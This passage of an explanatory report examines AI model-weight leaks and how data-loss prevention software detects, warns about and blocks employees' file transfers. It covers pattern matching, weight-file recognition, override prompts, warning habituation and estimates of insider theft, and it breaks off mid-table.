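A fingerprint normally identifies the company that received the copy, not the employee who posted it, unless the developer gives each person a separate file. It also can't retrieve the leaked copy. It is mostly useful as a deterrent, so the developer has to tell recipients about it. Even then, it may have little effect, since expected punishment made no significant difference to people's intentions to break security rules in the survey by Guo and colleagues.

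The LLaMA torrent contained a cruder clue to the leaker's identity, a download link. If Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, as shawwn assumed, it could look up whose link was in the torrent. But shawwn was guessing about Meta's system, and even a unique link would identify only the approved applicant, who may have forwarded it to a colleague.

### Access without a file

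If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can log every request, improve the model's safeguards and close an account. The Mythos case shows that outsiders can still get in, but they don't necessarily get a copy of the weights.

Interfaces don't suit everyone. Researchers who study how a model works inside need its weights, or an interface that exposes much more than its answers. A hospital may refuse to send patient records to a developer's server. One compromise is to deliver the weights in a form that works only on approved machines. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE presented an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it doesn't yet show that the method would stop a determined recipient from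 using the weights on other machines.

### Whether the leaks did good

Supporters of the leaks point to what people did with the models. VentureBeat noted that the leak, not Meta's limited release, first gave developers worldwide full access to a GPT-class model. The researcher shawwn expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, because using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time that bad actors tend to lack. A strict license also restrains only the researchers who obey it, and after a leak they have to wait for permission while everyone else experiments.

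The senators accepted that open models help outside experts find and fix weaknesses. They objected that a developer can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but can't change copies it doesn't control. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, but LLaMA wrote one. That shows LLaMA had few safeguards, though not that the leak led to more fraud. Neither side had counted the benefits or the harms.

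Stanford's researchers built Alpaca, an early chatbot based on LLaMA, with weights that Meta had approved them to use, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. A commenter in *Ethical issue(s)* claimed that Llama 2 wouldn't exist without the LLaMA leak, but Meta already favored sharing its models with researchers, and it is hard to know what the company would have done without the leak. Meta published Llama 2's weights later in 2023, so the leak probably brought forward public access to such models by months, which also limits how much harm it can have added.

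A leak months before release matters more when the model can find security flaws. Anthropic gave companies early access to Mythos so that they could strengthen their defenses before a wider release, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. If one of those companies had held the weights and an enthusiastic employee had posted them, attackers would have had the same tool while the companies were still fixing the flaws.

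## How data-loss prevention software detects a copy

Miqu leaked from a customer's computers, which Mistral had no way to monitor. An AI developer can run data-loss prevention (DLP) software on its own staff's machines, but how well it works depends on where the company installs it and how it recognizes sensitive files. Most recognition methods look for words and numbers in text, so they work poorly on model files.

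### One upload, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to finish a customer spreadsheet at home. At six in the evening she opens Chrome on her managed laptop and drags the file into her personal Google Drive. Software in several places could inspect this transfer or a similar one:

| Place | What software there can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Files that she uploads, prints or copies to a USB drive | Anything on a computer without the software |
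| Browser | Files and text going to websites | Transfers by other programs |
| Web gateway | Web traffic that passes through the company's checking server | Email, USB drives and traffic that takes another path |
| Email gateway | Outgoing messages and attachments | Everything except email |
| Company cloud storage | Files in the company's own accounts, and who can open them | Her personal Drive |

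According to *Get started with endpoint data loss prevention*, Microsoft's software for individual computers covers only Windows 10, Windows 11 and the three latest versions of macOS, and only after the employer has enrolled the computer. With a Chrome extension, it can also detect attempts to upload a sensitive file to a cloud service. According to *Data Loss Prevention*, Cloudflare's gateway scans the entire body of a web request, including Office documents and chat messages. It does not scan email or traffic that the customer has excluded.

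Most web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway has to decrypt it before scanning it. *Implementation of Security Systems for Detection and Prevention of Data Loss/Leakage* (Hassan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes one arrangement, in which the employee's connection ends at a proxy server. The proxy decrypts the data, passes it to a scanner and makes its own connection to the website. The browser accepts this because the company has installed a security certificate on the laptop. If someone has encrypted the file itself and the company doesn't have the key, the design blocks the transfer.

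Next, the software identifies the file's type. Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, writes that the company's device software uses the MIME type, a standard code for a file's format, so changing the file name's extension makes no difference. The software then extracts the text from the spreadsheet and collects context, such as who is sending the file, from which folder and to which website.

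A rule combines a condition with an activity and an action. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* gives the example of a rule that blocks every activity on files containing credit card numbers. A company can instead log the upload, warn the analyst or hold the file until someone has reviewed it. Hassan and colleagues prefer to encrypt the file and let it through, so that a thief doesn't notice and try another route. The analyst in the example would then be unable to open her spreadsheet at home.

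### Patterns and a million order numbers

Pattern rules detect data with a fixed format. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains how they work in Purview, its data-protection suite. Each rule has a main element, such as nine digits in the form of a US Social Security number, and can require supporting evidence, such as the words "Social Security", within a set number of characters. More supporting evidence gives the match a higher confidence level. High confidence has the value 85, which reflects how much evidence the rule found, not the percentage of such matches that are correct.

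For card numbers, the main element must also pass the Luhn checksum, which was designed to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be divisible by 10.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the checksum valid. A random 16-digit number therefore passes one time in ten, and a retailer's list of a million 16-digit order numbers produces about 100,000 false matches. If the list also contained 50 real card numbers, the software would find them all, but only about one match in 2,000 would be real. Checking whether the opening digits are ones that card brands use would remove many false matches, but not if the order numbers all begin with 4, as Visa's card numbers do.

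Checking nearby words usually helps more. In the rule described in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a number that only passes the checksum gets low confidence. It gets high confidence if there is also a card-related word, or a date in the format of an expiry date, within 300 characters. The list of words includes "credit card" and "Visa", but also "transaction number" and "reference number". The result for the retailer depends on how the list is laid out, assuming that it contains nothing but order numbers and headings:

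| Layout of the list | Low-confidence matches | High-confidence matches |
|---|---|---|
| One column headed "Order" | 100,000 | None |
| One column headed "Reference number" | 100,000 | One or two, close to the heading |
| "Reference number" on every line | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Microsoft advises companies to act on low-confidence matches only when there are many of them, say 20 or more. That prevents an alert about one stray number in a letter. It doesn't help the retailer, because a list of 200 order numbers contains 20 false matches on average.

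Requiring nearby words also makes the software miss real data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, ran four detectors on 1,773 scanned documents from lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Of the documents with a Social Security number, Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio found 97%, Google's DLP service 93%, Amazon Comprehend 77% and the language service in Microsoft's Azure cloud 70%. Some numbers had their label in a column heading far above them, and others had no label. The test didn't count false alarms, so a detector with a high score could have raised many. The 70% doesn't apply to Purview, which is a separate product with its own rules.

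Microsoft has since moved Purview toward fewer false alarms. In *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (2026), the company announced stricter distance limits in Purview's built-in rules and warned customers that some content would no longer match.

Matching a pattern also doesn't show whether the text is sensitive. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a DLP system for AI coding tools, gives the example of a working access key for Amazon's cloud and a sample key in a manual. Both have the right format, but only the working key grants access.

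### Comparing files with known records and documents

A company with a list of its customers' card numbers can check each match against that list. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a table of up to 100 million rows that a company can refresh daily. Before uploading the table, the company converts each entry into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and it is impractical to recover the data from a well-protected hash. The software hashes what it finds in an outgoing file and looks for the result in the table.

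This almost eliminates the retailer's problem. There are 10^15 16-digit numbers that pass the checksum. If the table holds a million real cards and the order numbers are random, each false match has a one-in-a-billion chance of being in the table. The chance that any of the 100,000 false matches is in the table is about one in 10,000.

Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* says that the method minimizes false alarms. That claim is therefore plausible, although the document gives no measured rate. The method's main weakness is that it misses anything that isn't in the table, such as a customer who signed up after the last refresh. In Microsoft's version, the software looks up the main element only after a pattern has found it, so it also misses anything the pattern misses.

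Companies can use document fingerprints to detect copies of standard forms. An administrator uploads a blank patent application, for instance, and the software turns its wording into a hash. It then flags outgoing documents that share enough of that wording, whether the form is blank or describes a secret invention. Microsoft lets administrators set the required share between 30% and 90%. A low setting catches more partly rewritten forms but also more unrelated documents with similar phrases. Microsoft also offers an exact setting, which fails after any small change to the text.

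Microsoft's fingerprints don't work on password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files larger than 4 megabytes. Each customer can have about 100 fingerprints, so the method is better suited to a few important templates than to everything a company writes.

### Labels, trained classifiers and a file's history

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that an author or a program attaches to a file. The software only has to read the label, so it can protect a strategy memo that contains no telltale numbers. NCSC gives the example of holding back "OFFICIAL SENSITIVE" material sent to an address outside the government. Most errors come from the labeling, as when a hurried author leaves a sensitive file unlabeled or a cautious one marks a harmless file as confidential.

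Trained classifiers learn a category from examples. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* specifies 50 to 500 documents that belong to the category and 150 to 1,500 that don't. Someone then corrects the classifier's first predictions. A classifier can recognize a contract whose wording differs from all of its examples, but it also makes mistakes that are hard to explain to the employee affected. Microsoft's custom classifiers support only English.

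Classifiers can be much less accurate on unfamiliar documents than published figures suggest. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) cites earlier systems with accuracies of about 97%, but says they didn't handle the mix of documents found in real organizations. Larson and Leach found that models trained to sort documents by their appearance lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, though models that read the text lost only 3 to 4.

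A classifier that correctly labels 97% of both sensitive and ordinary documents can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose staff send out 10,000 documents, of which 100 are sensitive. The classifier catches 97 of the sensitive documents but also flags 297 ordinary ones, so about three in four alerts are false. Microsoft's *Identify sensitive data using trainable classifiers* suggests combining a classifier with a pattern, for example by flagging contracts only if they mention an amount over $100,000.

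Language models can consider more context. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested detectors on 2,061 columns from 66 real tables, in which a column might list the addresses of people or of public offices. They measured precision, the share of flagged columns that were sensitive, and recall, the share of sensitive columns that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Seconds per column |
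|---|---|---|---|
| Google's DLP service | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 | Not given |
| Qwen3 14B, a language model that looks at the whole table | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.62 |

The two conventional tools were wrong about nearly half the columns they flagged and missed more than a third of the sensitive ones. That is much worse than Presidio's 97% for Social Security numbers, but this test covered 27 types of personal data, many of which have no fixed format. Patterns are good at finding numbers with a distinctive form, and Larson and Leach cite a study in which language models did worse than patterns on Social Security numbers. Qwen3 14B is now an old, small model, so current ones would probably score higher.

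Using a language model to check documents can itself expose them. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that cloud-based DLP products require companies to upload sensitive documents to a vendor for checking. The paper promotes a system that runs on the customer's own machines, but its objection is fair.

Some products instead trace a file's origin. They might record that a file came from the finance database, that someone renamed it and that its contents then went into a presentation. When someone tries to move the presentation out of the organization, the software applies the rule for finance data without analyzing the slides. This method typically raises false alarms over harmless files from sensitive places and misses copies when the file's history has a gap, for example because the file was on a computer that the software doesn't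 cover.

Independent tests of complete DLP products are rare. The German security company ERNW published a test of two products in 2009, before most companies had moved their files to the cloud. The two academic tests above examined detectors for personal data, not complete products monitoring real employees, and neither included model weights. A company should therefore test a rule on its own documents before relying on it. Purview lets administrators upload a sample file and see how many matches it produces at each confidence level.

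### Company accounts, personal accounts and home computers

The analyst's personal Google Drive and her employer's may have the same web address, so blocking the site would also stop legitimate work. DLP software has to identify the account. Depending on the service, it can look for several clues:

- The email address with which the user signed in. The browser extension or the gateway can record it at login.
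- An identifier for the customer organization, which many business services include in their web addresses or in the data that the browser sends.
- The service's own refusal. Google and Microsoft let a company's gateway add a list of approved organizations to login requests, and they then turn away other accounts.

An account with a company email address may still be outside the company's control. As Verizon's figures showed, some AI users sign in with a work address but bypass the company's login system. The opposite error occurs when staff upload to a customer's shared folder, which a simple rule treats like a personal one because it belongs to another organization. If the software can't identify the account at all, the company has to choose between blocking some legitimate uploads and letting some personal ones through.

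Netskope reports that 77% of organizations had real-time controls on data going to personal applications in 2025, up from 70% a year earlier. These controls covered Google Drive at 43% of organizations and personal ChatGPT accounts at 28%. Netskope counts personal and company accounts separately, but doesn't explain in its report how it tells them apart or how often it misclassifies one.

None of these clues helps on an unmanaged device. Suppose the analyst opens her work mailbox on the family computer and saves the spreadsheet there. The mail service may record the download and detect that the computer is unfamiliar. But the family computer has no DLP software, and its traffic doesn't pass through the company's gateway. Nobody at the company can tell whether she deletes the file that night, copies it to a USB stick or leaves it in a folder that is automatically backed up to a personal account.

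The NCSC recommends that technical controls also cover personal devices, contractors and home working where applicable. In practice, this means either installing management software on those devices or not letting them download sensitive files.

### Recognizing model weights

A checkpoint contains billions of numbers in a form meant for computers and almost no readable text, so pattern rules, classifiers and document fingerprints have nothing to analyze. The smallest 70-billion-parameter file discussed earlier is also nearly 9,000 times the size limit for Microsoft's fingerprints.

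Weight files can be missing from the ordinary logs. Microsoft's *Explore Endpoint data loss prevention* lists the file types whose use the software records on a device even when no rule matches, mainly office documents, plain text and source code. Microsoft's *Enhanced content extraction and file type coverage for DLP on Windows devices* (2024) described a plan to raise the number of types the software can scan on Windows from about 40 to more than 100, and the change had launched by July 2025. But scanning more formats for card numbers doesn't help with weight files, which contain none. Microsoft also lets companies write rules for unscannable files based on their extension or type, which is more useful for weights.

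Software can identify the common weight formats from the beginning of the file. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", followed by a description of the model. A safetensors file starts with a readable list of its tables of weights, including their names, dimensions and number format. From the dimensions, software can calculate that a file holds 70 billion parameters after reading only a tiny part of it. It can also compare the file's layout with the layouts of the company's own models.

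The software could identify a copy of an unreleased model by its layout if that layout is distinctive, even after quantization, as long as the converted file keeps the dimensions. But fine-tuning a public model doesn't normally change its layout, so a company's confidential version of Mistral Large 4 would have the same layout as the one that anyone can download.

Hashes are much more specific. If the storage system calculates a hash whenever it saves a checkpoint, the DLP software can recognize an identical file anywhere, whatever its name. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does converting the file to another format. For the company in the earlier example, with 140 copies of its model, the list of hashes would need an entry for every distinct version, and a researcher who quantized one of them would have a file that wasn't on the list.

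If a company hashes each table of weights separately, the hashes may still match after a conversion that only repackages the numbers, but not after quantization, which changes them. Hashing a 140 GB file at one gigabyte per second also takes over two minutes, and a gateway can't finish until the last byte arrives. Unless the gateway holds the file back, almost all of the model will have left by then.

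| What the software checks | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| File format and layout | A public model | A format that the software doesn't recognize |
| Exact hash | Almost none | A converted, quantized or retrained copy |
| Size of the transfer | A video, dataset or disk backup | A 168 MB adapter |
| Source location | A log file from the checkpoint folder | A copy that was already in another folder |
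| Destination | A new partner missing from the approved list | A file that later leaks from an approved place |

Combining these checks reduces false alarms. Suppose 500 researchers each move ten weight files a week, nearly all of them between approved systems. A rule based on format alone would produce 5,000 alerts a week. A rule that also requires an unapproved destination would flag only the unusual transfers. It would still catch the researcher's newly quantized file on its way to a personal Drive, because it doesn't depend on identifying the original model. Someone would still have to find out whether the file was a public model and why the researcher was sending it.

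This approach works well against convenience copying, because a researcher who wants to test a model over the weekend has little reason to disguise the copy. It is much weaker against someone who tries to hide what they are sending, and even when DLP software raises an alert, other copies may have left unnoticed.

Coverage may matter more than the choice of rule. AI developers mostly train models on Linux servers, which aren't on Microsoft's list of supported devices, so the software would cover a researcher's laptop but not the cluster where the checkpoints are. Administrators can also exclude folders from inspection, and may be tempted to exclude one that receives hundreds of gigabytes every two hours. Microsoft's software doesn't monitor excluded folders, even if the company has chosen to log all other file activity. Files shared by link don't pass through the laptop either. For these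 routes, the company needs the storage system's access logs and limits on where the servers can send data.

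## Warnings, justification prompts and overridable blocks

When DLP software flags the analyst's spreadsheet on its way to her personal Google Drive, the company still has to decide what happens to the upload. Most products offer several choices between letting the file go and stopping it:

| Response | What happens to the file | What the analyst sees | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
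| Log only | It leaves | Nothing | That it left |
| Coaching prompt | It leaves if she continues | A message about the risk | Whether she continued |
| Required reason | It leaves once she gives a reason | A question | Why she says she needs it |
| Soft block | It stays unless she overrides the block | A refusal with a way around it | That she overrode it, and usually why |
| Hard block | It stays | A refusal | That she tried |

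In practice the middle rows overlap, because a soft block usually prompts the user for a reason. Microsoft's software for individual computers offers "audit only", "block with override" and "block", and since March 2025 it has also offered "allow" and "off".

### What the employee sees in Microsoft's version

Suppose the analyst attaches the spreadsheet to an email in Outlook instead. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* describes a "policy tip" that appears above the list of recipients while she is still writing. The default text is "Your email conflicts with a policy in your organization." If the company allows overrides, she can open the details, choose "Override", and either type a business reason or report that the software made a mistake.

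For actions on the laptop itself, such as copying to a USB drive, the warning is a small pop-up. Microsoft's user guide shows one with a list of ready-made reasons and a box for writing a different one. A company's list might include "A customer needs this file" and "My manager approved this". Microsoft (2025) announced in December that administrators could add their own message or a link to the pop-up. The link could open a form for borrowing a laptop.

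The software logs the reason and any report of a false alarm, and administrators can read both in Purview's DLP reports. The company can also set the software to email the file's owner, the last person who changed the file or someone else the company names. Microsoft suggests using the false-alarm reports to adjust the rules. The software doesn't require anyone to read the reasons, so the company has to give someone that job.

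Microsoft's example of a policy on personal data uses three of the responses:

| Items of personal data in the document | Shared with | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | Colleagues | Notice only |
| More than five | Colleagues | Block, with an override for a business reason |
| More than five | Outsiders | Block, with no override |

(No rule covers a document with exactly five.) The reasoning is that colleagues sometimes need to share such data, but nobody should ever send it outside.

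An override can have wider effects than the employee realizes. If a document breaks several rules, she sees only the tip for the most restrictive one, and overriding it overrides all the others. A company therefore has to check that the strictest rule on its most valuable files does not allow overrides.

### What a prompt is supposed to do

Some employees don't know that a tool is risky, and for them an explanation may be enough. Dane Blackmore, who runs Netskope's New Zealand team, said in Netskope's *View from the Frontlines* (2023) that this is true of most people who use unapproved file-sharing sites. He sells the product, and Pho's case shows that people also copy files when they know the rule. A prompt still interrupts these people at the moment of copying, when they may change their minds, and leaves a record if they don't.

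A prompt also weakens the excuses that Siponen and Vance studied. Someone who has clicked through a message about the rule can't claim they didn't know it. If the message also offers a laptop to borrow, the excuse "I had no choice" is harder for anyone to believe, including the person making it.

The wording of the message probably matters, because perceived risk deterred people in the survey by Guo and colleagues, but approval of the policy didn't. Microsoft's default message mentions only a policy. A message such as "This file would stay on a computer that we can't update or wipe" gives the analyst a reason to stop.

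Finally, the reasons people type can reveal a need that the company hasn't met. Blackmore gives the example of a company that already pays for Salesforce, where someone who opens Microsoft Dynamics, another customer database, sees a pop-up asking what they need that Salesforce can't do. The IT department can use the answers to decide what to buy. At an AI lab, thirty answers saying that the remote connection keeps dropping would be a good reason to fix it.

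A company can introduce these responses gradually. In Microsoft's sample policy, a fictional company called Contoso begins with alerts that only administrators see, so they can find false alarms before the rule interrupts anybody's work. Once Contoso has checked that the rule works, it adds a block that staff can override by giving a reason.

### How many people stop

The only large counts of what people do after a coaching prompt come from Netskope, which sells such prompts and uses data from its own customers. For AI tools, it reported in July 2024 that 57% of users changed what they were doing after a coaching alert, and in January 2025 that users chose not to proceed 73% of the time.

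The rise from 57% to 73% may not be an improvement, because one figure counts users and the other seems to count warnings. Netskope's figure for the share of organizations that use coaching fell from 65% to 34% between the same two releases, almost certainly because Netskope changed what it counted.

People who see a prompt have already tried to send something, so it is reasonable to credit the prompt with most of the stops. It is much less clear what they did next. An employee who cancels an upload might remove the customers' names and try again, switch to the company's own AI tool, or photograph the screen with a phone, and Netskope would count each of these as a success.

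If someone sees ten prompts in a year and each has a 73% chance of stopping them, the chance that they go ahead at least once is 96%. This calculation treats each prompt as an independent chance, but in practice some people will stop every time and others never will.

The wording of a warning may change how many people click through it. Blackmore described an Australian customer that relabeled the "proceed" button "accept the risk". He said far fewer people then went on to the riskier application, but gave no numbers.

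Academic work on prompts inside chatbots is at an early stage. *Safety Nudges*, a September 2026 study, tested warnings that appear while people use ChatGPT or Claude, but participants saw them for only about a week. According to the paper, its measures don't establish whether anyone's later behavior changed.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers have shown overridable warnings for much longer than DLP software has, and to far more people, but evidence from browsers applies only indirectly to DLP prompts. People may take browser warnings more seriously because those warnings protect the user, while DLP prompts mostly protect the employer.

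Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted what users of Chrome and Firefox did after 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. The users had agreed to share data with the browser makers. The share who ignored the warning and continued depended heavily on its type:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
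| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about malware and fake sites were almost always correct. The identity warning often appeared because a harmless site was misconfigured, and users had presumably learned this. Staff would probably learn the same about a DLP rule with many false alarms, like the one that flagged order numbers as card numbers.

Requiring more clicks didn't seem to help. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past the identity warning, but 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware and fake-site warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users continued more often. But when Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer people toward the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

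Linux users continued past Firefox's fake-site warning 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no protection against typing a password into a fake site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be more willing to take risks. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but it is discouraging for AI developers, whose machine-learning engineers might also assume that a warning is meant for other people.

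### Learning to click through

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. The most useful field experiment on this, published in 2018, studied permission warnings on phones rather than warnings about copying data.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge their credit card, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew this. The students believed the app store was independent of the researchers. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw nearly five warnings a day.

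At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in color, symbols or animation still rejected 76%. A separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

All the students knew the rule, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They were trying to finish a task and the warning was in the way, as it would be for someone taking work home. The decline might be smaller among employees with a job to lose, and it might have continued after the third week.

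As people get used to everyday notifications, they can also start to pay less attention to security warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* studied this effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, and found that it was weaker for warnings that look different from ordinary notifications or require a different response. Microsoft's pop-up is a small, temporary message, much like a new-email notification.

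Some of the research is less certain. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt to repeat an earlier study of habituation to warnings. The 2019 team added a cash incentive and used a different statistical test, and apparently could not reproduce the original result.

Most employees see too few DLP prompts to get used to them, so habituation is mainly a risk for the few people who cause most of the alerts. If every violation produced a prompt, the four or five heaviest violators in the earlier example of a 1,000-person company would see more than two per working day and would start ignoring them long before their colleagues did.

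Companies can also reduce the number of prompts. Palo Alto Networks' *End User Coaching* explains that its software shows only one notice per incident within 30 seconds, so an employee who quickly retries the same blocked upload six times sees a single message. It is harder to choose how long the software should remember a decision. Weinberger (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, found that eight browsers had four different policies on how long to remember that a user had ignored a warning. Asking again annoys people who think the alarm is false, but if the software never asks again, a single mistake becomes permanent. If the analyst sends the same report to the same accountant every Friday, the company should approve the accountant's address and stop asking.

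### Teaching people in the moment

*TrainShield* (2026) argues that DLP software mostly blocks actions without helping people understand why, and proposes giving them a short lesson when a block occurs. Evidence from phishing training suggests that the benefit may be modest. In this training, many employers send staff fake versions of phishing emails, which are fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link, and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

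*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a randomized trial of phishing training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message. The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

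The choice of email mattered far more than training. About 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, and 31% fell for one about vacation policy. Convenience copying may be similar, in that a bad connection the night before a deadline could easily outweigh the effect of last month's training.

Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Fatigue doesn't explain the low completion rate, because employees completed later sessions about as often as the first (24% and 23%). Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who started one and didn't finish. This may partly be because people who finish lessons differ from those who don't, although people who finished non-interactive lessons did no better afterwards.

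An earlier experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped, but that emails meant as a deterrent worked about as well. Among employees who received only training, 0.7% fell for all three test emails, compared with 7.9% of the control group. If such reminders work as well as training, the content of the training probably isn't what helps.

Phishing training reaches people after they have made a mistake they didn't recognize. A DLP prompt appears before the file leaves, to someone who knows what they are sending. The phishing results are therefore a reason to doubt that a prompt will improve behavior next month, but they are weak evidence about whether it can stop today's upload. They are also a reason to use one or two sentences instead of a training page.

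### Empty reasons

People in a hurry may type "work" or a row of dots into the reason box, and some don't have to type anything. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Purview DLP Behaviours in Outlook Desktop*, manojviduranga (2026) reported that staff could send a flagged email without choosing a reason. Another user replied that this was normal unless an administrator changed a setting. The policy also had no block, and according to Microsoft's documentation, a rule that only notifies can't require a reason. A company could believe for months that it was collecting reasons while its staff skipped the question.

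An empty reason still has some value, because it records that the person saw the warning and went ahead. Answers chosen from a list are easy to count, while a text box gives more detail from the people who bother to use it. People can give false reasons in either format, and an override alone is weak evidence of motive.

The answers are worth collecting only if someone reads them, which is feasible in most companies. Netskope's average organization has 223 AI violations a month. If every one produced a prompt and 27% of people went ahead, there would be about 60 reasons to read each month. The quarter of organizations with the most violations average 2,100 a month, which would produce about 570 reasons, or some 27 per working day. Reading those would be a tedious part-time job, and the prompts would soon serve no purpose if the reviewer approved everything.

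### Work that moves out of sight

Blackmore warns that an outright block can annoy an employee and make them try harder to get around it. If the analyst can't upload the spreadsheet, she might photograph it or read the figures into her phone, and the company would know less than if it had let her override the block. This objection is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal because successful workarounds don't appear in the logs.

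Some evidence suggests that blocks work when people don't need what the company is blocking. In 2025, 90% of the organizations on Netskope's platform blocked at least one AI application, and they typically blocked about ten. The number of AI applications that Netskope tracked grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the average number in use at an organization rose only from six to eight. Netskope can't count what employees did on their own phones at home.

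The obvious remedy is to tell people what they can do instead, by including in the block a link to an approved tool or a way to ask for an exception. Palo Alto Networks lets a company put a request button in the notice. Someone else then decides, so employees have a legitimate way to request a transfer but can't approve their own.

### When to block outright

A soft block does almost nothing to stop a thief, who can choose a reason from the list like anyone else. It may even help the thief by showing which files the software recognizes. The log of the override would be useful in court, but only after the file was gone. Over a fast office connection, a thief can upload a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model in five minutes, which is probably less time than a security analyst would need to notice the override and phone someone.

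For most office files this is tolerable, because few of the people who override a block are thieves and each file is worth little. Model weights are different, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Consider only the people who would override a soft block, since the others would stop either way. A hard block is the better choice if:

chance that the copy is stolen × loss if it is stolen > cost of the delay

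Suppose that a delay costs $2,000 of someone's time and that one home copy in a thousand ends up with a thief. These numbers and the losses in the table are invented, although the loss for the checkpoint is in line with published estimates of what it cost to train GPT-4.

| File | Loss if stolen | Expected loss per copy | Cost of the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer spreadsheet | $100,000 | $100 | $2,000 | Soft block |
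| Unreleased checkpoint | $100 million | $100,000 | $2,000 | Hard block |

A soft block would make sense for the checkpoint only if the chance of theft were below one in 50,000. A stolen model might also harm others besides the developer, which strengthens the case against a soft block.

Researchers rarely need personal copies of model weights urgently, which weakens the case for letting them override a block. A researcher who wants to try a few prompts over the weekend needs access to the model, which the company can provide without letting the file leave. Sending weights to a hosting partner is legitimate, but it doesn't go through anyone's personal Drive. Similarly, according to Akhawe and Felt, browsers let users continue past a warning that might be a false alarm, but not when an attack is certain.

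DLP software can't always tell a company's fine-tuned model from the public one it came from, so it is hard to be certain that a weight file should be blocked. Blocking a public model by mistake does little harm, because the researcher can download it at home from the original publisher. A hard block on every large file would be much more disruptive, as it would also stop videos and datasets that people need to send. A company could block outright any file that comes from its checkpoint storage or matches a known hash, and use a soft block for weight files of unknown origin going to a personal account.

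A few legitimate requests will remain, such as one from a researcher who needs a checkpoint for a demonstration somewhere without a reliable connection. The researcher should be able to ask a colleague with the authority to approve the copy and get an answer the same day. If answers usually take a week, researchers will find copying routes that the software doesn't cover.

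## Telling convenience copying from theft

An engineer who overrides a block and types "finishing this at home" may be telling the truth, but a thief could leave the same log entry.

Convenience copying also gives thieves cover. In Netskope's data, nearly a third of users upload something to personal storage each month, so one more upload doesn't stand out. Other loose habits help thieves too. In late 2023 a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, secretly went to China to raise money for his own company, leaving his badge with his intern, who swiped it at the office so that he would seem to be there. According to The Wire China, she later told a court that he hadn't mentioned the fundraising, and that it wasn't unusual for colleagues to swipe each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

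### What an alarm is worth

An investigator can ask how much more common a piece of evidence is among thieves than among innocent people. Bayes' rule turns the answer into odds:

odds of theft after the evidence = odds before × (share of thieves who show it ÷ share of innocent people who show it)

At Netskope's rate, 3,100 people in a company with 10,000 staff would upload files to personal storage in a given month. This example assumes that five of them are thieves, and that the company's software raises an alarm about 90% of the thieves and 2% of the 3,095 innocent uploaders. The five, the 90% and the 2% are invented.

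The alarm is 45 times as likely to go off for a thief as for an innocent uploader (90% versus 2%), but only about 7% of the people it flags are thieves, because only one uploader in 620 is a thief. Among 3,100 uploaders, it flags on average 4.5 thieves and 61.9 innocent people.

Now suppose investigators check whether each flagged person disguised the files, for instance by pasting their contents into new documents. Assume that 80% of thieves and 4% of innocent uploaders disguise their files. About 3.6 thieves and 2.5 innocent people remain, so the thieves' share rises to about 59%. However, 1.4 of the five thieves are no longer among the suspects.

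The result depends heavily on the number of thieves, which no company knows:

| Thieves among the 3,100 uploaders | Thieves' share of people flagged | Share among those who also disguised files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 23% |
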